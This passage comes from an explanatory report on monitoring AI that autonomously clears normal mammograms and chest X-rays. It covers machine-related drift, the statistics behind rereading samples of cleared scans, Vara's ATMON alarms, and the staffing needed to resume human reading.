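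### Checks that never reach a cleared scan

Hospitals often find reading errors by comparing two opinions of the same scan. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits become impossible when no radiologist reports the scan. They also doubt that reports of harm could replace the audits, since staff seldom report problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal.

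The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), recommends tracking how often AI and people disagree. In its example, a rise in disagreement about collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% over two audits would trigger a review. But cleared scans have no human report to compare with the AI's result, and the simpler of the two audits it describes starts from X-rays that the AI flagged. The guidance leaves sample sizes and limits to each department.

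At the Šeškinė clinic in Lithuania, software compares radiologists' reports with the AI's findings and raises an alert about once every 30 to 60 days. This checks the radiologists, but Oxipit describes no similar check on the occupational X-rays that ChestLink clears.

Cervical screening has a longer history of auditing normal results. American regulations require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of negative smears, according to *Focused rescreening of NILM Pap slides from women ≥30 years of age* (Sturgis, Schaaf and Tickman, 2013). The CDC, the US public health agency, says an accurate miss rate has to come from a random sample. *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing* describes a Thai project on this model, which covered 330,075 smears from 124 laboratories over five years and found 0.63% abnormal.

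A service has other signals too, but each leaves something hidden.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and software records | Same day | A change in equipment | Whether the change matters |
| AI scores and share of scans cleared | Days to weeks | A shift in how the AI treats images | Missed cancers that leave the overall scores unchanged |
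| Recall rate | Weeks | A change on the scans people read | Errors on cleared scans |
| Random human rereads | Days to years, depending on numbers | Cancers that people can see | Cancers that people also miss |
| Cancer detection rate | Months to years | A large fall in cancers found | A small rise in missed cancers |
| Interval cancers | Months to years | Cancers that everyone missed | Errors by the current software |

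Interval cancers are the best check on what both AI and people overlook, but they are few and take years to appear. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 10,000 women would have about 18 within two years, so three extra cases could easily be due to chance. By the time a British service has followed women for a full three-year screening round, it may be using a different version of the AI.

### When the X-ray machine changes

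An AI system can become less accurate without any change to its software, a problem called drift. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) show in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* how much an AI's scores can depend on the machine that takes the X-ray. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three models of machine. They set the threshold at 23 out of 100, the score that best balanced sensitivity and specificity overall.

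The table shows what would have happened if the AI had cleared every scan below that threshold. The cancers are those that ordinary screening found, and the last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Median AI score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Scans below the threshold | 76.5% | 77.3% | 95.0% |
| Cancers below the threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
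| Cancers per 1,000 scans below it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

An audit of the whole programme would have found an average of about 0.9 per 1,000 and missed a tenfold gap between Siemens and Philips machines. Blum and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each machine, but this reduced missed cancers on the Philips machines only from 12 to eight.

The researchers suspect that the AI had too little training on Philips images. The numbers are small, and iCAD designed the product to assist radiologists, so the study doesn't give a miss rate for a certified clearing system. But the product was licensed for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed so much. A site that switched from Siemens to Philips machines could have immediately become much less safe.

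An update to an existing machine can have a similar effect. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a Scottish service where the X-ray machines received a software update. The AI system Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the update and 24% to 39% afterwards. The first human reader's accuracy hardly changed.

Staff would soon notice a fault that tripled recalls, because it would create so much work. An update that lowered the scores would be harder to notice, because the AI would clear more scans and readers would have less work. Lower scores are also more dangerous for autonomous clearing, and the Philips scores differed in that direction.

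Mammography systems vary across the United Kingdom, which gives such faults many chances to occur. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 mammography machines. It found seven models, each in use with between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software and several kinds of image processing. One centre had settings that no other centre used. A threshold that is safe in one unit may therefore be unsafe in another, so each combination of machine and software needs its own test before the AI clears any scans from it.

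### How many scans do people have to reread?

If people reread some cleared scans and find no cancer, the miss rate may still be above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of finding no cancer in n scans is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the readers would notice any cancer. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). So if a service rereads 6,000 scans and finds no misses, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.5 per 1,000.

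Even with a good system, 6,000 rereads would probably include at least one missed cancer. In a Norwegian study, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, an AI could have cleared 70,447 mammograms, including 21 with cancers that screening had found, or 0.3 per 1,000. At this rate, 6,000 rereads would include about two cancers on average, with a 17% chance of none.

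Noticing that a system has got worse takes many more rereads. The approximate number needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ is

n = (1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a doubling from 0.3 to 0.6 missed cancers per 1,000 scans, n is about 27,000. In a sample of that size, the service would expect eight missed cancers at the old rate and 16 at the new one.

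Rereaders also miss cancers. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, warn that laboratories can't simply calculate their miss rate from rescreened smears, because rescreening has a high miss rate too. The problem could be as bad for mammograms, since a single reader would have missed about half of the cancers that the AI would have cleared in AITIC. If rereaders find only half of the cancers, a service needs twice as many rereads to find the same number.

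| Purpose of the audit | Rereads if readers catch every cancer | Rereads if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 0.5 per 1,000, if no misses appear | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Detect a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 per 1,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 |
| Detect a rise from 0.3 to 3 per 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chest X-rays: detect a rise from 2.5 to 5 significant misses per 1,000 | 3,200 | 6,400 |

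The third row uses two misses as the threshold for raising the alarm. A local audit of about 1,000 or 2,000 rereads after a change of machine would probably detect a tenfold rise in misses, which is roughly the size of the Swiss gap.

A single site would take too long to detect a doubling. If it screens 10,000 women a year and the AI clears 63.6% of their scans, as in AITIC, rereading 10% of the cleared scans gives 636 rereads a year. At that rate, reaching the 27,000 needed would take 42 years. Rereading 2% of cleared scans across the whole English programme would provide that many in one year.

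Mammograms are quick to read, so services could manage the rereading if they pooled it. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, another Norwegian study, gives a reading time of 30 to 60 seconds per screening examination. At that speed, 54,000 rereads take 450 to 900 hours. Unnecessary recalls may be a bigger problem than the time. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled about 1.2% of the women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal. At that rate, 27,000 rereads would lead to about 320 recalls.

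The rereading should happen before the letters go out, so that women whose cancers it finds benefit immediately. It should also include some old scans with known cancers, to keep the readers alert and measure how many cancers they overlook, which the service needs to know to correct its estimate. About 100 of these scans would measure the share of cancers readers catch to within roughly ten percentage points, provided the cancers are as faint as those the AI misses.

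Choosing which scans to reread by their AI score would save little effort. In the Norwegian data, cancers were only slightly more common among scans that scored 6 or 7 (0.4 per 1,000) than among those that scored 1 to 5 (0.3 per 1,000). A second AI could be a better guide. Stanford HAI, a university institute, describes a monitor that its researchers tested on brain bleeds, which compares one system's result with those of five other models. Rereading scans on which the models disagree might find more misses per hour, but a service would still need a random sample to estimate the miss rate.

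### Vara's alarm system

Vara has published only an outline of how it monitors autonomous clearing. According to Vara, its ATMON software tracks each site's operating point, detection and recall rates, mammography hardware, system health and "daily performance signals". If the signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara says this happens in real time, in a press release reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026).

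Neither account gives the limits, how often sites have crossed them, or how long the system takes to detect a fault. Neither mentions people rereading a sample of cleared scans. Vara's older description of its monitoring includes a link to the cancer registry and quarterly reviews with radiologists. The registry could supply data on interval cancers, but only after a delay, and the reviews cover scans that radiologists read. On its news site, Vara acknowledges that most of what it learns about new hardware and silent IT failures "stays inside the company".

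ATMON could plausibly catch some faults quickly. If the AI usually clears 77% of scans and suddenly clears 95%, as on the Philips machines, the change would stand out within about 100 scans. Other researchers have had some success with this approach. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* keeps a running total of small departures from normal in an AI's outputs, so that a persistent shift eventually triggers an alarm. This doesn't require knowing which patients have disease.

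But an alarm for change won't go off if the AI has worked badly on a machine from the first day, or if it starts to miss a rare kind of tumour while its other scores stay the same. Cancer detection can't serve as a daily signal, because a site that screens 10,000 women a year finds only one or two cancers a week. When researchers ran Google's system in the NHS, they had to rely on recall rates at first, and *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that large weekly variation made drift hard to detect.

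If a site checks one signal every working day and reverts whenever the signal is more than two standard deviations from normal, chance alone would trigger about 11 reversions a year. Widening the limit to three standard deviations would reduce that to fewer than one, but smaller faults would go unnoticed for longer. A company that wants to avoid disruption has a reason to choose wide limits, so screening programmes should see the limits and help set them.

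Vara also offers ATMON to customers whose radiologists still read every scan. Those sites could safely test it by counting its false alarms and checking whether it detects known changes of machine. Vara could then publish the results before any service relies on ATMON while using AI to clear scans.

### Who reads the scans when the AI stops?

Going back to full reading protects women only if the service has enough readers to do it. Under AITIC's rule, 36.4% of the human readings remain, so returning to double reading would require about 2.7 times as many readings from the first day. If only one person had been reading each remaining scan, as Vara's certificate allows, it would require 5.5 times as many.

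In the earlier example, a service reduced its screening readers from 20 to seven. Each of the seven would go from 5,200 readings a year to about 14,300. At 59 seconds a scan, their weekly reading time would rise from about 1.6 hours to 4.5. That looks manageable for a few weeks, especially since screening is only part of a breast radiologist's job. The Norwegian study of radiologists' time found that halving their screening work would have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload.

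Working without the AI for a long time would be harder. The seven readers would have to give up some clinics, biopsies or other scans to cover the extra reading, and Norwegian readers found fewer cancers at very high volumes. If the seven kept to their usual hours, each week without the AI would add a backlog equal to 1.75 weeks of their normal reading. The 13 who had stopped reading would be out of practice, and in Germany they might have lost their licence to read.

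Outside reporting companies or neighbouring services could help if one site's X-ray machine had a problem. They could help much less if a faulty AI update affected every customer at once. Vara's software runs on more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If all those sites used AITIC's rule and then had to stop using it, they would need about 318,000 extra readings a month.

A service could agree in advance to read every scan once during an emergency. If two people normally read each scan the AI doesn't clear, this would raise the workload to only 1.4 times its usual level. The service would miss the cancers that only a second reader finds, about 9% of the total in the English data, but this would be safer than leaving scans unread or continuing to use a faulty AI.

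AI clears a smaller share of chest X-rays in most hospitals. If it cleared a fifth, switching it off would give staff a quarter more X-rays to read. But Nash and colleagues report that about 330,000 X-rays in the UK are already waiting more than 30 days for a report, so there may be nobody free to do even that much extra reading. For occupational checks at Šeškinė, where AI clears about 80%, staff would have five times as many to read.

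The service also has to deal with the scans that the AI cleared before anyone noticed the fault. American health officials faced a similar problem when regulators closed ten cervical smear laboratories between 1992 and 1994. According to the CDC, officials then had to respond to women whose smears those laboratories had examined. If a site with 10,000 women a year took three months to notice drift, it would have about 1,600 cleared mammograms to reread on top of its new work.

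Vara's comparison of ATMON with an aircraft autopilot works quite well for keeping skills in practice, since pilots still handle take-offs, landings and critical situations, and radiologists would still read the suspicious scans. It works badly for staffing because pilots stay on board while the autopilot is on, so an airline needs no extra people to take over. A screening service saves money from autonomous clearing mainly by using fewer readings, and it needs radiologists to resume those readings when the AI fails.

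### Normal scans for practice as well as audit

Mixing a random share of the cleared scans, unlabelled, into the ordinary reading list could help maintain both skill and staffing. Nash and colleagues suggest random allocation of normal chest X-rays to maintain skill, because they worry that people who see mostly abnormal scans will lose confidence in calling a scan normal. Nobody has tested whether the extra scans prevent that loss of confidence, though the volume studies suggest they might help readers avoid false alarms.

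The table uses the earlier example of a service with 20 readers, who each still read 1,820 mammograms after the AI has cleared the rest. Its figures are based on the assumption that one person rereads each sampled scan and catches every cancer.

| Cleared scans that people reread | Total readings per reader a year | Rereads by the service a year | Years to reach 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,850 | 640 | 42 |
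| 10% | 1,980 | 3,180 | 8.5 |
| 38% | 2,420 | 12,080 | 2.2 |

Auditing 2% of cleared scans is enough for a national programme but gives each reader almost no extra practice. A sample large enough to give readers useful practice, such as 38%, also provides a strong local audit, and would take each reader about ten hours a year. Services that want only an audit should therefore pool small samples, while those worried about readers' skills need much larger ones.

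A service could also have someone look briefly at every cleared scan. In cervical screening, a quick second look at all negative smears finds more missed abnormalities than a full rereading of a random 10%. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal. At that speed, one person could look at all 31,800 scans the AI clears in this service each year in about 141 hours, less than the 38% sample would take. This would no longer be autonomous clearing, and the tag might make readers careless. But it takes so little time that a service should have a good reason for not doing it.

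Sessions without AI would give readers practice at searching scans themselves. The evidence that such sessions preserve skill is weak, since the Polish endoscopists also worked regularly without AI and their detection still fell. Readers could also miss some cancers in women that AI would have helped them find. It would be safer for readers to record their decisions before seeing the AI's result, then send disagreements to a colleague. The recorded decisions would show over time whether unaided skill was changing.

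If those sessions included a random share of cleared scans, they would also serve as the audit and as practice for when the AI is unavailable. Readers would see the usual mix of normal and suspicious mammograms, without marks to guide them. The service would learn what the AI had missed and how well its readers could work alone.

Test sets are easier to organise. In the UK's PERFORMS scheme, screening readers judge difficult mammograms with known outcomes and then receive feedback. A set of 60 takes about an hour at normal speed. With test sets, a service can measure skill without waiting years for interval cancers to appear, and the study of thyroid scans suggests that prepared cases can improve skill somewhat. But readers behave differently in tests, so a good score doesn't guarantee good decisions on real patients' scans. Sets for overseeing AI should include cancers that the service's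 own AI has missed. The Royal College of Radiologists also recommends that staff practise overriding wrong AI results outside patient care.

Inserting known cancers into the daily list comes closer to real work. The experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that this is practical, but the laboratory simulation of breast screening suggests that it doesn't improve readers' skill. A few inserted cases are therefore more useful for auditing readers than for training them. The service would also need safeguards to keep false results out of real women's records.

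Services also have to decide how many readings each person must complete to stay qualified. A minimum of 5,000 would let only seven of the 20 readers in the example continue, while 1,800 would let all 20 continue. The English volume data suggest that the lower minimum would lead to somewhat more recalls, with little change in cancers found. That seems acceptable in return for a much larger reserve of readers. To compensate for the lower minimum, a new rule could also require set numbers of cancers, unaided readings and test cases.

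Trainees need protected lists because they are still learning to read scans. Nash and colleagues propose teaching lists of normal X-rays, or having trainees give a second report on cases that AI has called normal. Reading 3,000 mammograms this way would take about 49 hours at an experienced reader's speed. A trainee would take longer and would also need a supervisor's time. Trainees' readings could contribute to the audit if a specialist checked everything they flagged. But trainees may miss more of the hidden cancers, so their readings shouldn't count towards the miss rate until the service has measured how many they catch.

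To test whether it could take over, which none of these measures does, the service could switch the AI off for a week each year, preferably without much notice. For the service in the example, this would add about 1,220 readings, or roughly 20 hours of work, which is an extra hour each if 20 readers share it. If the service couldn't find those 20 hours in a planned week, it would have little chance of finding them every week for months after an unexpected failure.
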